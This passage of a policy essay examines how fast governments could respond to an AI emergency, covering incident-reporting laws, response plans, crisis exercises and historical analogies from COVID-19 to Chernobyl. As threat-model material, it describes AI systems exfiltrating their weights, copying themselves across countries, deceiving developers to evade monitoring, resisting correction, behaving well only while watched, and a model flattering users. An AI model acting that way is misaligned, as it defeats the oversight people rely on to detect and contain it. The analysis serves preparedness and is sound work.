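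Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect for some time. The amending law delayed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties that the delay would cover, even though the law did not change Article 73's date. Its reading is understandable, because a duty to report on high-risk systems is hard to enforce before the definition of "high-risk" applies.

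The most capable models come under separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines. For example, if a model copies its own weights out of the company, the company must report it within five days, then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the rules (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model or order its recall (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

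California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). According to the text on CounselStack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to work out which authority is appropriate and tell it. That authority may be a police force or a public safety agency.

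The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. In California, a loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But if a model copied itself to rented computers without hurting or deceiving anyone, the incident might not be reportable in California, while companies that have signed the European code would have to report it within five days.

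New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The limit applies once a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). This is useful because a company cannot delay the start of the 72 hours by waiting for its investigation to finish. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The public will also be able to report incidents, according to IRMI.

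| Rule | Applies from | The count starts when the company | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 August 2026, with the high-risk definitions following in 2027 and 2028 | Becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU code of practice | 2 August 2025 for the underlying duty | Becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
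| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Learns of the incident or reasonably believes it occurred | 72 hours |

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make it harder for a company to ignore warnings, as Knight Capital did. But an auditor who visits periodically is unlikely to be there when an incident begins.

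### What a reporting deadline leaves out

A reporting deadline limits how long a company can wait to tell the authorities about a problem once it has noticed it, but not how long it can take to notice. It usually doesn't require anyone to stop the harm by a set time either. Article 73 is a partial exception, because it also gives the national authority seven days after a report to take appropriate measures.

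Together, the two European limits allow up to nine days between a company learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and authorities taking measures, and up to 22 days for most other incidents. If the harm doubled every three days, it would grow eightfold in nine days and about 160-fold in 22. A conscientious company would report sooner, but the limits exclude the time before the company learns of the incident and the time the measures take to work.

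In multi-country studies of the 7-1-7 target, health services missed the early-response deadline much more often than the notification deadline. AI companies have more reason than local health workers to hide bad news, so notification may be a bigger problem for AI. But officials who receive a report within two days will still need people who can judge it and a way to act on it.

Reports that arrive too late to stop an incident can still be useful, because an authority that receives them from many companies can see patterns that no single company can. Japanese officials lacked such information during the attacks of autumn 2026. There is little evidence yet of how well the American system works. By 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13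 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Repairing a system can make it harder to investigate, so Article 73 also requires a company to tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The company doesn't have to wait for permission. Even so, staff who may have to fix a dangerous fault should know this rule beforehand and have the authorities' telephone number.

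### Plans for responding

China's government has begun to include AI in its national emergency system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI. The guidelines set four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of models' inputs and outputs.

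Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. These policies are triggers that belong to the prevention and monitoring phases. The researchers say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Their proposal could make an emergency less likely but would do less to help officials during one.

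A trigger also works only if people can tell when a model has met its conditions. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI companies publish quite different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They add that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. A company may have good commercial reasons for such a condition, but it means a dangerous test result alone may not lead to a slowdown.

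China's established chain of command should help it decide faster who is in charge. It may not help China recognize an emergency faster, since the country already had the same four-phase system when COVID-19 began.

Gruetzemacher's plan is for after people have lost control of an AI system. It uses automatic halts for accidental failures, which stop once people break the connection that drives them. A hostile system could adapt to a fixed response, so he wants people to authorise each step against it, starting with closer monitoring and isolation. In either case, officials would contain the system, then remove the threat, and only then lift the restrictions, because lifting them too soon could restart the emergency.

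Gruetzemacher's plan leaves out detection and verification, which he considers crucial but outside its scope. That is a large omission if AI emergencies resemble early COVID-19. The step-by-step measures also need someone to approve them, so they would face the usual delays in recognizing a crisis and deciding what to do. He accepts that some failures could happen faster than people can decide.

He also wants governments to make shutdowns less harmful by preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power. This may be his most useful proposal, because officials could act on weaker evidence if a false alarm did less harm. If acting on a real threat prevents 90 units of harm, cutting the harm from a false alarm from 10 units to 1 lowers the probability of a real threat needed to justify acting from 10% to about 1%. These preparations would also help in a power cut or a pandemic.

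### A pilot study of what governments would need

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tested a method for deciding what governments should prepare when nobody can predict which AI crisis will come. They collected nearly 30 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios they found most likely, they varied features such as whether someone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval.

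They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, a rater judges whether the capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. They judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Existing institutions seemed better able to handle biological threats and cyberattacks than loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the team says the response would fail if any one of them were missing.

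If they are right, partial preparation is worth much less than it appears. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of having each of 12 essential capabilities ready, and these chances are independent. It would have all 12 ready only about 28% of the time. With a 95% chance for each, it would have all 12 ready about 54% of the time. The true figures would be higher because the chances are not independent. A government that prepares one capability well has probably prepared others too.

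The claim that one gap makes the whole response fail also seems too strong. Raters had to answer yes or no on whether each capability was essential, but partial responses often reduce harm. Britain lacked enough tests in March 2020 and locked down late, but most epidemiologists think its restrictions saved lives. The claim is more plausible for a hostile AI system, since containing all but one of its copies might achieve very little.

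Mengesha and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative and their ratings as too few to support firm conclusions. They are somewhat more interested in the finding that bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries came near the top in most of the ways they ranked capabilities. But when they counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, containment rose and bringing institutions together fell close to the bottom, because coordination is useful in nearly every crisis but seldom ends one by itself.

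They recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis now and check which contacts they have with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps require few resources and would make sense even if all the ratings were wrong.

The pilot estimates what governments would need but doesn't measure what they have. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information about preparations in 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The review also found that emergency response and joint exercises between countries lagged behind. It may have missed secret plans, but companies and foreign governments can't help carry out a plan they don't know about.

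### What the pandemic exercises found

In an emergency exercise, officials act out a crisis to see whether their plans work. Two large pandemic exercises held before COVID-19 revealed many problems that governments left unsolved.

In October 2016, about 950 people from central government, local services and the health service took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient. For example, local officials doubted that care services could cope if hospitals discharged patients to free up beds. In March 2020, English hospitals discharged many patients into care homes without testing them first.

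The government had completed only eight of Cygnus's 22 detailed recommendations by June 2020, partly because officials had switched to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. That was a real emergency too, but preparing for a pandemic was easier to postpone because, unlike the exit, a pandemic had no set date.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, took place between January and August 2019. It simulated an influenza that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. They were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and the country could not make enough protective equipment. Both problems recurred in 2020. That March, the government transferred leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

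The British government had more than three years to act on what it learned from Cygnus. The American government had about five months between the end of Crimson Contagion and the country's first known COVID-19 patient, which was enough time to decide who would be in charge but not to build mask factories.

These exercises tested some stages of a response much better than others. Cygnus started in the seventh week of a pandemic, so it skipped detection and recognition, the stages at which officials lost most of their time in 2020. Players in any exercise also know that the threat is real within the game, so Cygnus could reveal a shortage of care workers but not how slowly ministers would accept that they had an emergency.

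The choice of scenario matters too. Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, so it gave officials little reason to practise mass testing or contact tracing. A smaller British exercise, Alice, had simulated an outbreak of the MERS coronavirus in February 2016 and led to a recommendation to compare quarantine with self-isolation, but Britain kept planning mainly for influenza. In autumn 2025 the government ran a larger exercise, Pegasus, which simulated the spread of a different kind of virus, starting from its emergence.

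### Exercises for AI crises

AI exercises have so far produced much less public evidence. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign agencies. It used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, with contributions from about 150 specialists. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about an attack on or through an AI system. It is mainly useful for cybersecurity incidents, where victims and officials already know one another.

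RAND used a game called *Robot Insurgency* in 2025 to explore a loss of control over AI. Participants played senior American officials facing damaging cyberattacks from an unknown source. They had to decide whether to blame a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own, and their answer affected what they were willing to do. A real government would face the same difficulty, and a mistake could lead it to retaliate against an innocent country.

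The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had run about 25 exercises by April 2025 to help it write its *AI 2027* scenario. Participants played governments, companies and AI systems as the technology advanced. Such games can reveal options that planners had overlooked, but they are poor evidence of how quickly institutions respond, because players cover months in an afternoon and the organisers decide how capable the AI is. Government AI institutes in several countries also ran a joint exercise in 2025, but its purpose was to improve how they test AI agents, not how they manage a crisis.

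Nuclear safety offers a better model for measuring speed. The IAEA regularly tests, sometimes without warning, the communication channels that countries maintain under the conventions adopted after Chernobyl. In June 2025, more than 75 countries took part in a 36-hour exercise about a simulated accident at a Romanian nuclear plant. An AI exercise could start much smaller. A government could arrange for a company to send a practice incident report at night, then time how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to order a shutdown.

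## The arguments from these cases to AI

People have used these histories to predict how governments would handle an AI disaster. Some expect governments to fail because they did badly with easier problems. Others expect a forceful reaction once the danger is obvious, and still others think the outcome depends on what governments prepare beforehand. Much of the debate is about warning shots, which are smaller events that make the danger of a future catastrophe plain.

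### Failing at an easier problem

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In early 2021 he urged people worried about AI to practise on pandemics. His example was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more contagious or more dangerous. He thought this should be relatively easy. Millions of people had just died, public money often paid for the experiments, and few researchers wanted to do them. By October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved almost nothing. His argument runs roughly like this:

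1. Governments did not stop research that could start a pandemic, even after COVID-19.
2. Restricting dangerous AI is much harder, because companies expect to profit from it and the danger is more abstract.
3. Governments that fail at an easier problem will also fail at a harder one.
4. Therefore a warning shot will not make governments handle AI well.

The first premise is good evidence only if COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from one, and a government that thought it came from animals had little new reason to stop the experiments. In May 2025 President Donald Trump, whose administration blames a laboratory, suspended federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments. This was a partial response, more than five years after the Wuhan notices and far short of a global ban.

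Spending on pandemic preparedness is a fairer test, since it makes sense wherever the virus came from. The results were mostly poor, with some exceptions. In the replies to Soares on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said that $30 billion for preparedness was dropped from President Joe Biden's main spending bill. Another thought that smaller sums were still going ahead, and a reader in Britain had found policy easy to influence during the pandemic.

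The third premise is the weakest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, replied that a government can be good at one thing and bad at another that is objectively easier. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons looks harder than stopping a few experiments, because a country gains so much from having a bomb. Yet only nine countries have one. Another reader pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure their allies. Neither condition clearly holds for AI.

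Demand for a technology may predict whether a ban succeeds better than difficulty does. As Kaj Sotala recalled it in the same discussion, research by Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. This fits the ozone record, in which governments banned CFCs from spray cans years before they tackled refrigerators. If so, AI will be hard to ban, because companies, customers and armies all want it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, adds that nuclear bombs never produced wealth for their owners. He expects more powerful AI to be worth more money until some unknown point at which it becomes catastrophic.

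One defender of Soares says the argument never depended on COVID-19 proving governments hopeless. On this view, AI demands a better performance than any government has ever given, so examples of ordinary competence don't show that governments can handle it. But ordinary competence might be enough if governments only need to enforce safety rules that most companies already accept.

Other critics, including Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, expected a warning shot to change what AI companies do, not what governments do. Companies can act fast on their own products, as OpenAI did with its flattering model. But *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. The company may then no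 longer see signs of a danger that is still there.

Two of the critics gave rough probabilities. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10%. If one happened, he gave about an 80% chance that society would shift serious effort to safety, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Eli Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75%, but he gave only a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn a disaster into a good future.

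Once a warning shot has happened, Larsen's figures imply a 56% chance of success and Lifland's imply less than 1%. The estimates differ partly because Lifland's question assumed that disaster would follow without the warning. Both wrote quickly. Still, they later worked together on *AI 2027*, and if two people with so much in common can differ this widely, the historical record alone probably doesn't settle much.

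How quickly an institution responds varies a great deal with the danger. Governments took 13 years to agree on CFCs, while American officials took three days to protect the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank. A fast crisis gets attention sooner because it does visible damage sooner. The pessimistic argument often overlooks this when it claims that institutions which took months or years over a slow danger will be hopeless against a fast one. But earlier attention stops helping once a crisis moves fast enough, because people need hours just to gather, understand a report and give orders.

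### Reacting strongly once the danger is visible

The optimistic argument starts from the lockdowns of March 2020, which few people had thought possible a month earlier:

1. When people see a serious and immediate danger, they and their governments take drastic measures.
2. Advanced AI will become visibly dangerous while there is still time to stop it.
3. Therefore people will take drastic measures in time.

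Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) gives the evidence for the first premise. (X-risks, or existential risks, are dangers that could end human civilisation.) Martin compared forecasts from early in the pandemic with what had happened by June. The forecasters had correctly expected governments to be slow and confused, but many had also wrongly expected the virus to spread almost unchecked. One predicted on 1 March that half the world would catch it and between 190 and 760 million people would die. Scientists advising the British government doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. European lockdowns cut the average number of people each patient infected to between 0.6 and 0.8. People also stayed at home where nobody had ordered them to.

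Sammy Martin calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke phrase in a Terry Pratchett novel meaning "we who are about to die don't want to". It is a strong, late reaction to immediate danger, and it requires no planning. In the United States, people seemed to become careful when cases rose and careless when they fell, so each patient went on infecting about one other person. This kind of feedback can still hold infections at a terrible level, and the country eventually recorded more than a million deaths.

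He also accepts that such a reaction is enough only if the danger is below a certain strength. Suppose each patient would infect three others if nobody changed their behaviour, and the reaction cuts that to 0.7, a fall of 77%. If the number had started at two, the same percentage fall would have brought it below 0.5 and ended the epidemic quickly. With a starting number of eight, each patient would still have infected almost two others, and cases would have kept growing.

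One reply to Sammy Martin is that staying at home also protected the person who did it. An AI company that stops work protects everyone a little but lets its rivals take the lead. This difference is serious because it suggests that the people best placed to stop an AI danger would have less reason to act than the public had in March 2020.

The essay *Warning shots* argues that powerful AI threatens politicians personally, so they should take it as seriously as a possible war. It points out that governments understood the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before they had seen one explode. But although leaders recognised this danger very quickly, they could not agree on what to do about it. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), the United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but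 the Soviet Union rejected its conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. Effective treaties came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis and two decades of escalation.

The second premise is harder to defend. Victoria Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, tested it on a favourable case, a slow takeoff in which AI transforms the world gradually. By the definition she uses, world output would double over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled in a single year. People should have time to learn from smaller failures, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious.

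Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, thinks institutions had all of these advantages with COVID-19 and most wasted them. Governments had seen SARS, and Western countries had at least a month's notice from China, but in March many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. She concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Some readers objected that most governments acted within about two months, which would be quick enough if takeoff lasts for years. That is right if the two months start when the danger becomes visible. But AI could grow for years while people mostly see its benefits, and the danger might become visible only late. Krakovna was more hopeful in a later comment. She thought governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so they may improve with practice, at least on dangers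 like those they have already faced.

In Sammy Martin's own AI scenario, people ignore a series of small disasters, then suddenly panic and ban AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late. A reader replied that even a timely ban might hold for only a few years, because better methods would let people build the same system with less computing power. Suppose the most dangerous systems need 10 to 100 times the computing power still available under the ban, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. The ban would hold for two to four years. That would be valuable if people used the time to make AI safer, but not if they treated the ban as a solution.

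Strong reactions also fade. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Never again will we make Covid-19 a warning shot or a dud* (2020) describes how quickly people forgot the 1918 influenza pandemic. Many people now think the Y2K bug, a fault that threatened computers when the year changed to 2000, was a hoax. Engineers fixed most of it in time, but some spy satellites still stopped working, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a Down's syndrome test. One of Soares's critics cites Y2K as proof that governments can act on a warning. It probably is, but the success left the public less inclined to believe the next warning.

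Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who worked on COVID-19, thinks the pandemic is informative about crises that unfold over weeks or years, in which governments have some role, people can see at least part of the danger and the general public is involved. These could include companies gradually handing over their decisions to AI, or a smaller AI disaster prompting a rush of research. The pandemic is much less informative about a system that escapes and gains power within hours. Emergency shutdowns and trading halts are closer comparisons for that kind of crisis than the delay in February 2020 or the lockdowns in March.

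### Preparing beforehand

A more cautious argument makes speed depend on preparation:

1. Institutions have acted quickly when the organisations, powers and remedies they needed already existed.
2. Few of these exist for AI, but governments and companies could create them.
3. Therefore the speed of the response to an AI crisis depends largely on what they prepare now.

One comparison of past crises, written for people who work on AI governance, identifies five conditions for a warning shot to lead to an international agreement: an existing institution that can bring countries together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned interests, and a solution that is ready to use.

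The comparison includes the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, but very little radiation escaped and no treaty followed. That December the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl. Here is how the five conditions apply to the main cases, judged from the histories above:

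| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Not until after the treaty | Virus yes, origin disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned interests | Little reason to negotiate | Enough for a modest treaty | Increasingly | No |
| Solution ready | For American plants | Yes | Partly | Partly |
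| Agreement | None | After 5 months | After 28 months | After more than 5 years, not yet in force |

The conditions fit the cases fairly well, as expected, since they came from those same cases. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those combinations, so many other lists of conditions would fit just as well.

The ozone hole also fits the conditions less well than it first appears to. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the hole, and DuPont had said that substitutes were about five years away. A clear cause and a finished solution therefore can't both be necessary, and perhaps neither is. The condition about aligned interests is close to saying that governments agree when they are willing to agree, and it is hard to check before they have done so. The comparison presents the list as a rough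 guide, not as a way to make predictions.

A list drawn from other crises would be a better check. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues studied the financial crisis, COVID-19 and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. They conclude that crises lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all major powers, technical experts already have authority, and institutions for coordination exist. Both lists include existing institutions and a clear problem, which gives those two conditions some support, though both studies used COVID-19 and both were written by people who knew about Chernobyl.

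Chatham House says that people diagnosed the financial crisis quickly because they understood how it spread. This is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's transcripts, which show that officials took 13 months to accept that emergency loans would not be enough. The mechanism seems to have become obvious in hindsight, after Lehman Brothers failed, as the cause of the ozone hole did.

WannaCry shows that a crisis can end quickly with little help from institutions. The program locked people's files and demanded a ransom, and within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had received no central advice in time. That evening an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name that the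 program checked before running. This check worked as an off switch, which the attackers may have built in by mistake.

Both lists cover agreements, which usually come after most of the harm has happened. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident, but residents of Pripyat had waited 36 hours for evacuation buses. In an AI emergency, the response in the first hours may matter far more than a later treaty.

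Better evidence for the conditional argument comes from comparing decisions within a single crisis. In September 2008, American officials expanded the currency swap lines within days because the arrangement already existed, but the same officials had to wait for Congress to approve new capital for banks because they lacked the power to provide it themselves. They knew much the same things and faced similar market conditions in both cases, so the difference in speed was probably due to the powers they already had. South Korea's rules for approving tests quickly also support the argument.

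This evidence is about how quickly institutions act once they recognize a crisis, and preparation seems to help less with recognizing one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster becomes a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. In 1988 a student accidentally released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself and, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, stopped about 10% of the early internet within a day. Nobody was monitoring for such a program because nobody had considered it plausible. The first computer emergency response team was formed only afterward, too late to respond to the worm.

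Wilkinson and colleagues recommend agreeing on most of an AI treaty in advance, so that governments can adopt it when a crisis makes that politically possible. Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol. The United States had led work on a draft years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. Wilkinson and colleagues also want government AI safety institutes to have formal roles in a crisis, and rival states to set up emergency lines like the one between Moscow and Washington. These steps are sensible, but they mostly shorten the time governments take to decide. Someone still has to notice the problem and persuade the leaders on each side to act.

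### Where AI differs from the earlier crises

Some features of AI would make a response slower than in the earlier crises, and others would make it faster:

| Feature | Stage most affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is sure whether an AI, a criminal or a state caused the harm | Recognition | Longer |
| Copies run in many countries | Decision and effect | Longer |
| The system hides or resists correction | Detection and effect | Longer |
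| States compete over AI | Decision | Longer |
| A few companies own the largest computing facilities | Effect | Shorter |
| A company can switch off its own model | Decision and effect | Shorter |
| AI helps the responders | Detection and recognition | Probably shorter |

Doubt about who or what caused harm is less of an obstacle to stopping it than to punishing those responsible or preventing a recurrence. The WannaCry attack was over within a day, long before governments formally blamed a group linked to North Korea. But a company may hesitate to shut down a profitable AI model if it isn't sure the model is responsible.

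Copying is a harder problem because it makes removing only some of the copies much less useful. Suppose responders remove 90% of a system's copies and the rest double every day. The total returns to its original level in just over three days. If they remove 99%, it does so in less than a week. The Chernobyl reactor spread fallout over Europe, but the source stayed in one place, so the Soviet government could deal with it by itself. If a system has copies in 20 countries, the slowest of the 20 governments may determine when the response takes effect.

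An AI system that resists correction would have no close parallel in the earlier crises. The coronavirus evolved, but it could not learn the government's plans and adapt to them. If an AI system could recognise what investigators were looking for, it could behave well while they watched, and every test that found nothing would reassure officials. This could delay detection indefinitely, which is the main reason to doubt any estimate of response time based on past disasters.

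Rivalry between countries mainly slows decisions. Wilkinson and colleagues think that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies, and that China cannot let outsiders inspect its companies' confidential models. The Cold War did not prevent the treaties that followed Chernobyl, but they required little of the countries that joined. An AI shutdown would require much more, and a government that switched off its most advanced systems would want proof that its rival had done the same.

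The concentration of computing is probably the most important of the features that help. A handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips, and a few others run the largest data centres. Officials would therefore have to deal with only a few organisations, whereas health officials in 2020 had to change the behaviour of billions of people. But this advantage shrinks with time, because better software lets people get the same capability from less hardware. A crisis involving a company's newest model should therefore be easier to contain than one involving a model that is two years old and available to download.

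OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering model is evidence that a company can switch off its own product in about a day once it wants to, at least when the model doesn't resist and no hospital depends on it.

AI could also help people search records for signs of trouble, find weaknesses and write fixes. There is little evidence yet of how much time this would save in an emergency. Leaders would still have to make the decision, and if they suspected one AI system, they might reasonably hesitate to trust another's advice. Someone who replied to Sammy Martin goes further and expects very persuasive AI to weaken any law against it.

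Most of the helpful features apply while an AI system still runs on its developer's computers, and most of the harmful ones matter more after it has left them. The earlier crises may therefore make us too pessimistic about an AI failure inside a company and too optimistic about one that has spread. The time available to respond depends heavily on how quickly someone notices that a system is about to leave or has just left.

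### Acting fast against the wrong target

A fast response can also be a disaster. About 18 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, although Iraq had not carried them out. The government said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but investigators found none. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025) argues that an AI catastrophe far short of human extinction might likewise make extreme measures politically possible, including measures with little connection to what happened. For example, after a criminal used AI in a terrible attack, power might pass to people who mainly worry about AI taking over. They could be right about that danger and still choose bad policies or carry them out badly.

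Politicians may be slow to correct such a mistake, because when both parties have supported an emergency measure, neither gains much by admitting that it failed. By the 2004 presidential election it was fairly clear that Iraq had no such weapons, but the same essay notes that the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, criticized the decision only mildly, probably in part because he had voted for the war.

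The threshold rule for false alarms needs a correction to cover this. It assumes that the measure works if the threat is real. Let q be the probability that the measure addresses the actual cause, and suppose that a misdirected measure costs as much as a false alarm. Acting then beats doing nothing only if

p > C/(q(B + C))

If B is 90 and C is 10, a measure that is certain to work is worth taking when the threat's probability is above 10%. If the measure has only a one-in-four chance of addressing the cause, the threat's probability has to be above 40%. This still favours precautions with a low C, but it counts heavily against those with a high C that somebody wanted before the crisis and now presents as the answer to it.

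A frightened government could react as forcefully as the optimists predict and still make the danger worse. One reader of Soares's essay worried that American leaders who took AI seriously would see it mainly as a race against China and hurry to build the dangerous system first.

In a reply to the Iraq essay, David Manheim argues for more investment in clear plans for governing AI after a warning shot. He is right that people in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plan is available. But the invasion of Iraq also had supporters already in place, and removing Iraq's government had been official American policy since 1998. Critics therefore need to examine a plan before the crisis, when they can still object to it without seeming to side with the enemy.

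The powers that make a response fast also make errors harder to catch. Wilkinson and colleagues note that authority concentrates in a crisis, which lets officials bypass people who could block them, some of whom would have been right to do so. The Treasury's first draft of the 2008 bank rescue would have barred court review. Congress took about two weeks to pass the law, and markets fell in that time, but the final version allowed review. An emergency power over AI could avoid some of this conflict between speed and catching errors if it took effect at once and expired after a few weeks unless a legislature renewed it. This would work for disconnecting a data centre, but not for a military strike on one, which could not be reversed.
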